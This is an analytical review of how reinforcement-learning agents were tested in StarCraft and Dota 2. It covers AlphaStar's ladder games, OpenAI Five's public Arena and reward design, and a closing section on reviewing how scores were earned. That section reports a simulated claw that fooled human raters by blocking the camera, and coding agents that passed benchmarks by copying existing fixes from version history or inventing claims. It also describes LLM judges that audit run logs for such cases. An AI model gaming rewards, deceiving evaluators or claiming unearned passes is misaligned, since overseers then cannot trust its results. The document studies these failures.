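With ten training configurations, MAPPO's win rate fell by almost two-thirds on new ones. LEICA's also fell, but it still won more than half of its battles. More variety in training did not help either method generalize in this experiment, although the rows are not strictly comparable because the test configurations also differed.

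LEICA gives agents an extra reward during training. It first learns which parts of the battle the agents' actions change immediately, such as their own positions, and which depend mainly on the enemy. The agents then earn more for changes of the first kind that are likely to affect the enemy's response or the reward still to come, for example by moving to draw enemies away. When Kim and colleagues removed this extra reward but kept the part of LEICA that identifies the kind of enemy the team is facing, the win rate against unseen configurations fell from 56.5% to 28.1%. Recognizing an unfamiliar opponent therefore seems to help little if a team hasn't learned how to influence it. The extra reward is a proxy, so agents could in principle exploit it, much as they exploited the reward for damage. But Kim and colleagues judged the teams by their wins, so a team that collected the extra reward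 and lost its battles would have scored badly.

Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, extended SMAC-HARD with enemy teams trained with standard algorithms, then froze those teams and held some back for testing. Across three small maps, teams trained with their method won 98% to 100% of battles against familiar opponents and 86% to 98% against unfamiliar ones. The new opponents could be hard to beat. On the map with three stalkers against three zealots, an earlier method called LIAM won about 40% of battles against familiar opponents and hardly any against unfamiliar ones.

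They also compared two versions of their method. One infers from its observations how the opponent is playing and adjusts, while the other learns a single policy to use against all opponents.

| Map | Adjusts to the opponent, seen → unseen | Single policy, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% → 89% | 96% → 87% |
| 2s3z | 98% → 98% | 98% → 92% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100% → 86% | 98% → 87% |

The version that adjusts did only slightly better on two of the maps and no better on the third. A team can therefore beat most of these opponents, including new ones, with one good way of fighting, so a high win rate against them is weak evidence that the team can recognize an enemy's strategy. On one of the maps, 2s3z, policies that saw only the time step had matched ordinary ones against the original opponent. Repeating that test against the new opponents would show whether the battles now require agents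 to watch the enemy at all.

In both of these 2026 studies, the unfamiliar opponents were fixed before they met the team, and none had trained to beat it. Gleave and colleagues' runner also coped with simple unfamiliar opponents, but not with one that had trained against it. We therefore can't infer from the win rates against unseen enemies how badly these teams could lose to such an opponent.

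## AlphaStar on the human ranking ladder

Unlike scripted and frozen opponents, a person can change plans in the middle of a game. DeepMind's AlphaStar was the first agent to beat professional players at the full game of StarCraft II. In December 2018 it won 5–0 against both Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind published the results on January 24, 2019, and MaNa beat AlphaStar in another game, played live, the same day.

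### Ten wins and a live loss

*Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reports one human win in eleven games, but that total combines two systems. In the ten December games, AlphaStar received the details of every visible unit on the map, while a person sees such detail only for the part of the map on the screen. The version that lost the live game had to move a virtual camera, as a person does. A reader commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) proposed listing the two systems separately, as 10–0 and 0–1.

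The ten wins are also weaker evidence of competence than they seem. All were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally plays Zerg. AlphaStar won all five games against MaNa, but with so small a sample, a 95% confidence interval for its win rate against him would reach down to about 48%. DeepMind had also trained hundreds of AlphaStar agents against each other and used a different one for each game, so a weakness that MaNa found in one game might not exist in his next opponent.

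*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, attributed the ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the view of the whole map. As evidence, it cited the camera version's rating of over 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, almost as high as the whole-map version's. But those ratings came from games between AlphaStar agents, so they could not show how the camera version would handle a tactic that those agents never used. Against the camera version, MaNa scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which overpowered the agent's mass of Stalkers.

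One loss is also weak evidence. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa: the agent handled the camera badly, it had trained for only seven days, or AlphaStar had always had obvious flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one. Korzekwa thinks the first two matter most but finds the third hard to dismiss.

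### When speed replaces strategy

By DeepMind's figures, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, lower than MaNa's 390 and TLO's 678. These averages don't show what the actions were for, so Korzekwa went through the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came in battle, and nearly every action in them mattered. MaNa's came early on, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders.

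Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 replays of professional matches. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute for five seconds outside combat, but usually only 200 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 in combat, while AlphaStar's peak in combat was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa is not an expert player and had to judge which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is large. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a clarification conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

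Speed matters because good control can make up for a smaller army. A player who pulls back each wounded soldier just before it dies keeps more soldiers shooting than an opponent who loses them one by one. Blizzard designed the game around the number of soldiers a person can manage like this. An agent without that limit can win with a plan that would fail at human speed, so its win is poor evidence that the plan was good. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO, who later joined the AlphaStar team, said that before the team tightened the limits, AlphaStar often favored a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack.

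The opposing view is that playing fast depends partly on thinking fast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that people can click on predetermined spots quickly enough to control individual soldiers, but working out where to click slows them down in a real game. On this view, AlphaStar's speed reflected real skill at quick tactical calculation, which is different from the superior strategy DeepMind had also claimed.

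### Anonymous games on Battle.net

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports the later test, which addressed both complaints. AlphaStar played on the European ladder of Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. A ladder is a ranking that players climb by beating others of similar strength. AlphaStar now had one agent for each race, and each agent played against all three races on four maps.

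The new agents had to use a camera, which hid some information about enemy units outside its view. They could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. According to DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), one such action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, because it combined selecting a unit, choosing an ability and choosing a target. Processing added a delay of about 0.11 seconds. The agents also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 0.37 seconds later, so they could react late to a surprise. The professional player TLO approved these conditions, although he was also one of the paper's authors.

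Battle.net chose the opponents from players who had agreed to take part, and AlphaStar played under anonymous account names. The team tested it at three stages:

| Stage | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | Above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 days of reinforcement learning | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days of reinforcement learning | 30 | Top 0.15% on average |

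Some players identified AlphaStar's anonymous accounts. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays from these accounts showed actions that a person would find extremely difficult or impossible. Korzekwa writes that the suspected accounts also never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that good players rely on to select their units. It is unclear whether anyone recognized AlphaStar during a game. Players discovered the accounts after about 50 games of the middle stage, and the team ended that stage while the agents' ratings were still rising. The team spread the final stage's games over several accounts.

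### From wins to a rating

A ladder pairs players of similar strength, so even a very strong player may win little more than half the time. A rating corrects for this by taking the strength of the opponents into account. Blizzard's matchmaking rating, or MMR, predicts that a player rated $r$ beats an opponent rated $r_i$ with probability

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right),$$

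where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 144 points gives about 60%, and a lead of 568 points gives 84%. Vinyals and colleagues worked backwards, looking for the rating that made AlphaStar's actual results most likely. They checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, while Battle.net's own average for him was 6,336.

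The last column below applies the formula in reverse, as if all of an agent's opponents had had the same rating.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in the final 30 games | Rating | Share of players below | Implied rating of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | about 5,730 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | about 5,900 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | about 5,690 |

The Terran and Zerg agents both won 18 games, but the Terran agent's rating is 213 points higher because it faced stronger players. All three agents' ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league, and on average they place AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each agent played only 30 games, so a 95% confidence interval for its rating would extend roughly 250 to 300 points either way. That is too wide to show that the Terran agent was better than the Zerg agent,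 but all three were clearly far above ordinary players.

A percentile is a poor measure of how far an agent is from the best players. By the same formula, a player rated 7,000 would beat the Protoss agent about 90% of the time. All three agents were also rated slightly or clearly lower than TLO. The faster December version had beaten him 5–0, though he was not playing his usual race then.

The ladder results are therefore evidence of AlphaStar's strength against opponents who meet it without warning. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not "directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A player who didn't know the account was AlphaStar, and might never meet it again, had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it in later games. The December matches didn't test this either, because the agent changed with every game.

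### Exploiters in the training league

The best evidence on repeated play comes from how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. The training league contained twelve agents, four for each race. Each race had a main agent, which later played on the ladder; a main exploiter, which trained only to beat the main agents; and two league exploiters, which trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could handle. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as extra opponents, and had almost 900 by the end.

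A main exploiter resembles the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained against a robot wrestler, except that its opponents, the main agents, keep learning. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the league saved a copy of it and reset the exploiter to the agent trained only to imitate people. The main agents then trained against the saved copy.

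They also met their most difficult past opponents most often. If $w_B$ is an agent's win rate against a frozen opponent $B$, the league chose that opponent with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - w_C)^p},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $C$, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. Suppose that $p$ is 1 and an agent beats three opponents 95%, 70% and 35% of the time. It then plays 5% of these games against the first, 30% against the second and 65% against the third. Choosing opponents equally would spend a third of the games on one it already beats.

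Vinyals and colleagues tested how much exploiters help in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss agents. They gave agents an internal rating, on which a program that never acts scores 0 and the built-in "elite" opponent scores 603. They also measured how well a league does against other leagues when each side uses its best mixture of agents, which reflects how hard the league is to exploit.

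| League | Rating of the main agent | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

In the full league, the main exploiters' ratings fell during training, which the team took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. This evidence is indirect because the ratings came from games against the whole league, so an exploiter that specialized in beating the main agents could still have a low rating if it lost to the other agents. Each exploiter also trained for a limited time before restarting, so a longer search might have found weaknesses that it missed.

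For a second test, the team trained 17 validation agents outside the league, each committed to a particular human strategy, such as a "cannon rush", in which a player secretly builds gun towers next to the enemy's base. The main agents beat a growing share of these strategies during training. (The caption of the published figure reverses this share, but the figure's axis and the main text support the description here.) A strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games, so an agent could lose 79 games to a cannon rush and still pass. Like the unfamiliar opponents in the unit battles, the validation agents had not trained to beat the finished AlphaStar.

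Exploiters could not have produced this level of play without human data. When the team removed all human data from the smaller experiment, the agent's rating was 149, well below the 418 of the easiest built-in opponent. This fits the 2017 results, in which agents without human examples never beat that opponent. Even during reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received extra reward for following human strategies and a penalty for straying from the imitating agent's choices.

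### High ratings and forgotten opponents

Another of the smaller experiments compared ways of choosing opponents. For each method, the team recorded the agent's rating and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
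| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play's rating was only 21 points below the best method's. That gap could easily come from differences between training runs, even though the team used 11,000 games to estimate each rating. But the self-play agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its own earlier versions. DeepMind calls this forgetting, and compares it to a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, where each choice beats the one before it but the player makes no lasting progress.

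A rating can hide a weakness against one opponent because it combines results against many. An agent that beats nine opponents 90% of the time and a tenth 40% of the time still wins 85% of its games. Someone who knew about the tenth opponent could copy its strategy and win 60%. The agent's lowest win rate against any one opponent reveals this weakness, but only for strategies that some past version used.

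The full league had less of this problem among its main agents. Vinyals and colleagues searched the whole league for cycles of three players, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 made up of main agents alone. Most of the players were exploiters, which explains part of the difference, but newer main agents also consistently beat older ones.

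### Twice the speed, lower rating

The team also varied the limit on actions, again in the smaller experiment:

| Action limit compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on AlphaStar's action rate lowered its rating by only 4 points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may spend their training refining their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. This fits with TLO's observation that play became more diverse soon after the stricter limits came in.

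The result somewhat supports DeepMind's defense, because an agent that relied on speed should have played worse at half the speed. But the ratings came from games against other agents. Extra speed could still help a great deal against people, who can't match it, and the decline above 100% might disappear with longer training. Ladder games at half the limit would have tested the critics' objection more directly.

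### Whether the ladder comparison was fair

Vinyals and colleagues accept that nobody has a universally agreed definition of a fair match between a person and a computer in a real-time game. They report effective actions per minute, which leave out redundant clicks, for AlphaStar and its human opponents:

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | Humans, 99.9th percentile |
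|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's peak action rate was now lower than people's, but its average rate was slightly higher with every race. The human peaks may also include harmless repetition, such as holding down a key to train many units. In the suspected AlphaStar replays that Korzekwa looked at, the fastest bursts were about 380 actions per minute and happened outside combat, so AlphaStar no longer had the December version's most obvious advantage.

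*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) makes the fullest case that the comparison was still unfair, based on the 90 replays from the final stage. One of its arguments is that the Protoss agent took 58% more useful actions than its opponents, but this figure is probably too high. Liu calculated it by removing camera movements, which he estimates are about half of people's actions and a third of AlphaStar's. DeepMind notes that the game's counter leaves out camera movements, so Liu seems to have subtracted them from a figure that never included them. Without that step, Liu's numbers give AlphaStar an advantage of 18%.

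Liu's objections to the camera and to AlphaStar's accuracy are stronger. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar can't act outside its camera view, but according to the paper, that restriction applies only to certain actions, such as placing buildings. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. It also never selected the wrong unit by accident. In one game, Zerglings attacked its workers, and the two groups overlapped on the screen. Most people would have retreated, but AlphaStar fought back with its workers, withdrew each injured one in time and lost none. A person who copied that decision would probably lose workers to misplaced clicks, so it was good only for a player with AlphaStar's control.

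TLO found AlphaStar's control excellent but not beyond what a person could in theory achieve. He also saw it make clumsy mistakes, such as hitting its own units with an area attack. Players don't need identical abilities to be rated on the same scale, since humans also differ in speed and accuracy. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's win rates against stronger and weaker players closely matched the rating formula's predictions, as human win rates do. The ladder result is therefore good evidence that AlphaStar played at Grandmaster level through this interface, but weaker evidence that it understood the game as well as the people it beat.

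The replays give more reason to doubt AlphaStar's understanding. One player beat it with a variation on the cannon rush, although the validation agents had included a cannon rush. Another used Lurkers, which attack while invisible. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated in front of them for minutes, and AlphaStar never built a unit that could detect them, although it could have. A third laid down Creep, a ground covering on which Terrans can't build, and AlphaStar kept trying to build there for about five minutes. These cases show AlphaStar repeating a failed response, which an opponent with a second chance could exploit, but Liu selected them, so they don't show how often such mistakes decided a game.

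AlphaStar's openings were predictable too. In 93% of its games as Zerg, it built a second base early and then attacked with Ravagers. It played anonymously, so opponents didn't know to prepare for this opening.

### Successors and a reported rematch

Later systems did not settle the question. Liu describes SCC, an agent that beat professional players in June 2020. He estimates that it took many more effective actions than the ladder version of AlphaStar and infers from videos that it had no camera restriction, so its wins are open to the same complaint as AlphaStar's wins in December 2018. TStarBot-X is open source, but it was weaker than SCC and included some hand-written rules. Liu also released a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar, which helps researchers study the method but not the strength of the original agents.

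*Take That, Humans!* reports that members of the public queued to play AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. In a fan-forum discussion that includes youngjiddle (2019), one person reported that AlphaStar had beaten Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Another replied that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts. If both posts are right, AlphaStar could win a short series against a player well above its ladder rating, but under conditions that slowed him considerably. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, Serral knew he was playing AlphaStar, although five games gave him little time to study it.

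## OpenAI Five and four days of public games

For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. Players knew what they were facing and could try again after losing, whereas AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder didn't know what they were playing and had little chance of a rematch. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, but one team beat it ten times.

### A reduced version of Dota 2

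Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base toward the other along three paths called lanes. Heroes collect gold, mainly by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes.

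*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built the agent. Five copies of one neural network each control a hero. The network learned by self-play with PPO, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. It used hand-written rules to buy the agent's items, choose which abilities to improve and control the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes.

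The small pool also made it easy to choose heroes. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the agent's predicted chance of winning for each pairing in advance. A simple program then picked heroes on the assumption that the opponent would always make the best reply. With 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion ways to form the teams.

At each step, the agent received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see. A person can get the same information but has to move around the map and click on units and menus to find it. Berner and colleagues don't think this difference seriously distorts the comparison with people. The agent also lacked some information that people have. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the public games, OpenAI team member nadipity admitted that the developers had sometimes held the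 agent back without realizing it. For example, the agent had no way for a long time to see and attack a missile that one of the heroes fires.

### From losses in 2018 to a win over the champions

In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent had begun to beat amateur teams. It hoped to beat professionals that August at The International, the game's annual championship, with a limited choice of heroes as the only restriction. Berner and colleagues list the major matches that followed:

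| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Team of game commentators | 2–1 | Lost the game in which the audience chose the heroes |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Private games |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | A third party chose the heroes |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Private games |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Private games |
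| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Private games |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Public match |

The rules changed shortly before the two losses at The International. In the earlier August games, each hero had a courier that enemies could not kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), these couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes could attack almost without pause. The agent had less than a week to train with the normal single courier, which can die. OpenAI doubted that the change caused the losses. It thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written rules.

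The agent then trained for about eight more months. OpenAI (2019) attributes the agent's improvement to an eightfold increase in training compute, which brought its total experience to about 45,000 years of play. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although only the April version had trained on the newer release of Dota 2 they played.

More computing was probably only part of the explanation, because the team also doubled the size of the network's main layer and kept changing the training setup. After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final setup. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The team could therefore reproduce the result, but the win rate doesn't show whether Rerun shared OpenAI Five's weaknesses.

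OG lost the two April games in 38 and 21 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG had chosen its heroes for the first game to exploit what it thought were the agent's weaknesses. Two wins are little evidence of how the agent would do in a longer series, since a 95% confidence interval for its win rate extends down to about 16%. Luck is an unlikely explanation because ten straight wins preceded these two, though earlier versions of the agent won those games, against other teams.

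The match didn't show how the agent would do once opponents got to know it. Irpan (2019) recounts an interview in which N0tail, an OG player, said his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and that he expected them to start winning very reliably if they played 50. Berner and colleagues also accept that a single match, even against the champions, "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with. Learning systems often do badly in unexpected situations, and two games contain few of them. OpenAI therefore let the public play against the agent.

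### What 99.4% counts

The public test, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from April 18 to 21. In its competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes as soon as the teams had chosen their heroes. Without these games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, which lowers its win rate from 99.4% to 99.0% and raises its loss rate from 0.58% to 1.02%. The lower win rate probably understates the agent's performance, because people tend to leave games they are losing, and Berner and colleagues think only a few left for technical or personal reasons. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 4,075 wins, which exclude abandoned games, alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes them.

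Both rates depend on who played. Anyone could enter the Arena, so beating an average team there was much easier than beating OG. The teams that beat the agent were strong. GamesBeat reports that it lost to only 115 players, with an average rating of 6,500, and that 63% of them held the top rank, Immortal. The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, who needed 45 minutes.

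As with AlphaStar's ratings, a high overall win rate can hide a serious weakness that few opponents exploit. An isolated loss might come from a poor choice of heroes or an unusually good game by the opponent. But if the same team keeps winning the same way, other teams may be able to copy its approach.

### Ten wins with one method

One team won ten games in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three in a row, but this doesn't fit Berner and colleagues' totals, because it would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams. By those totals, at least 24 of the 29 winning teams won exactly once.

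Luck can't explain the ten wins. GamesBeat reports a win rate of 24% for teams that won at least once. This overstates a typical team's chances because it leaves out every team that never won. Even at that rate, a team would win ten games in a row only about once in 1.6 million attempts.

ONE Esports describes how the team did it. Its players spread out across the lanes to attack buildings and avoided fights between whole teams, a strategy called split-pushing. They also killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the agent's heroes struggled to break through. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and leave. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed, because the agent was slow to defend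 it.

Split-pushing avoided large group battles, which were the agent's strength. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on them. It had trained only against versions of itself, which probably gave it little practice against a team that refused to fight. It also couldn't adapt during the Arena, as a human team would have after losing three times to split-pushing. OpenAI's developers explained in the Reddit session that they had frozen the agent a few days earlier and that it learned nothing from the public games.

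Some of these weaknesses had appeared earlier. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about the August 2018 match against the commentators, describes human players escaping while invisible with little resistance, and the agent placing wards, which reveal part of the map, where they were little use. During the Arena, one of the developers said the agent's use of wards had probably been much better in August. The agent had therefore become far better at winning while making little or no progress on these two skills.

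Hand-written rules made the agent buy wards whether or not it had a use for them, which may account for part of the problem with wards. The developers suspected that heroes dropped several in one place just to make room for better items. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

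Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect ordinary game programs. The results mostly support this. Players shared the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, yet at most four teams besides the one with the streak won more than once, so the method was either hard to carry out or slow to spread. But the Arena lasted only four days, and Berner and colleagues do not report training an adversary against the frozen agent, which Gleave and colleagues did with their robots. Such an adversary could have played far more games than any person. The ten wins therefore show only the minimum extent to which the agent could be exploited.

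The Arena still revealed more than the match against OG or AlphaStar's games on the ladder. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a trick the agent couldn't handle, mainly because so many people would try. Visitors to a 2017 event had already found several such tricks against OpenAI's earlier one-on-one agent, which had beaten professionals.

### Why the agent didn't farm its reward

The reward for OpenAI Five seems prone to reward hacking. OpenAI rewarded wins as well as gold, experience, destroyed buildings and other signs of progress. At the start of a game, destroying a barracks, one of the buildings in the enemy's base, gives each hero more reward than winning does. An agent might have learned to collect gold forever, like the boat that circled in CoastRunners.

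One safeguard was that every reward except the one for winning or losing shrank as the game went on. A reward earned $T$ minutes into the game was multiplied by $0.6^{T/10}$. This table shows what each hero would receive late in training, when the team shared all rewards equally:

| Event | At the start | After 20 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
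| Collecting 1,000 gold | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Death of one of the team's heroes | −0.2 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

OpenAI introduced the multiplier because heroes become so powerful late in a game that the rewards from that stage would otherwise have dominated training. As a side effect, the multiplier made stalling less attractive.

The other safeguard was to subtract the opponents' rewards. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s reward before the subtraction, the hero received

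$$r_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} \rho_j.$$

Subtracting the other team's reward means that everyone gets zero if both teams collect the same amount of gold. It also addresses the kind of flaw that let SMAC's agents earn extra reward from regenerating shields. OpenAI Five gained reward when an enemy hero lost health but lost about as much when that hero healed, so repeating the cycle earned almost nothing.

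Neither safeguard rules out stalling by a team that is far ahead. Suppose the team could win after 30 minutes but spends another ten collecting 10,000 more gold than its opponents. With the discount factor from late in training, the delay lowers the value of the win by about 2.6 points per hero, while the gold adds about 1.5. With twice as much extra gold, the gain would exceed the loss. In practice, the agent tended to press its advantage, and its second win over OG took only 21 minutes.

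OpenAI also measured winning separately from the reward. It regularly tested the current version against a pool of 83 reference agents and calculated a rating from wins and losses alone. An agent that learned to collect gold without winning would have had a rising reward but a poor rating.

The reward differed from the goal in small ways. While looking for a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. The reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had missed the improvement. In a smaller experiment, they based an agent's reward only on winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. An agent could therefore learn to play without the additional rewards, although nobody knows whether it could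 have reached a professional level.

### Skill at which game

The evidence supports a claim of very high skill at the 17-hero game against opponents who play in the usual way. It doesn't support that claim for the full game of Dota 2, where much of the skill is in choosing among 117 heroes and responding to the other team's choices. One participant in a Reddit discussion started by gwern said nobody could call the full game solved "since it hasn't been attempted".

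The restrictions may also have protected the agent where it was weakest. Before the Arena opened, another participant in that discussion pointed out that split-pushing is the usual answer to the agent's style, and that the 17 heroes did not include those best suited to split-pushing. The team that won ten games split-pushed anyway. With the full choice of heroes, more teams could probably have done the same.

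The small hero pool also handicapped the professionals. They practice the full game and had little reason to study a version with 17 heroes, while the agent had played only that version. OG's loss is therefore weak evidence about how well people could play the restricted game if they took it as seriously as the full one.

OpenAI's developers argued that more heroes would mainly require more training. They spent several weeks training the agent with up to 25. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but was not improving fast enough to reach a professional level before the match against OG. In a smaller experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But the test games used just five heroes, which were in every pool, so the experiment measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning of those five, not how well the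 agent played the others.

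## Reviewing how a score was earned

People have found many shortcuts in robotics and strategy games by watching the agent, but an agent can also learn to fool the person watching. This happened with one agent in 2017, when OpenAI had a person judge the behavior directly instead of using a score.

### The claw in front of the camera

The agent was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated claw. An algorithm inferred its reward from the choices of a person who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the agent came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. Dharna and colleagues explain that this worked because the person saw the scene from only one viewpoint.

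The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This fixed one illusion, but training still favored whatever won the person's approval, which was a proxy like the points in CoastRunners.

A reviewer who looks only at finished runs is harder to fool, because the agent has had no chance to learn what convinces that reviewer. The advantage shrinks if developers use the reviewer's verdicts to train or select later agents.

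### Passes that were not earned

Agents built on language models are easier to review than a claw because the log of a run records the commands they issue and the files they read and write, often alongside the model's written reasoning. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) used such logs to review 3,810 runs that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. The runs came from 29 pairings of a model with a benchmark.

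A pass is unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability that the task is meant to measure. An unearned pass is also a violation if the log shows that the agent deliberately used a specific way around the task and that this affected the grade or was meant to. One agent fetched only the introduction of an article and made up a claim about what the rest contained. Its pass was unearned, but it was not a violation because nothing in the log tied the invented claim to a weakness in the grading.

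A fixed program first scanned each log for warning signs, such as commands that looked through a project's version history. A language model, the primary judge, then read the log, the warnings and the submitted work, and treated the pass as legitimate unless it found evidence otherwise. A second judge argued the opposite case. If the first judge had ruled the pass legitimate, the second looked for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge had ruled it unearned, the second read the first judge's reasons and checked whether the evidence supported them. If the two disagreed, another model decided. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

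The highest violation rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects. The usual violation was to find and use an existing solution, often from the project's own version history. The last column of this table uses Luo and colleagues' counts to remove every task with an unearned pass:

| Model | Pass rate | Violations among matched passes | Pass rate without unearned passes |
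|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 24% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 73% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 0% | 88% |

Fable 5 has a much higher pass rate than Fable 5.1, but a lower one when the unearned passes are excluded. The last column is a low estimate of ability, since an agent that copied a solution might also have been able to write one. The two companies' models ran on different sets of tasks, so their rows are not comparable. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task while the others had one, which raised both its pass rate and its chance of at least one violation.

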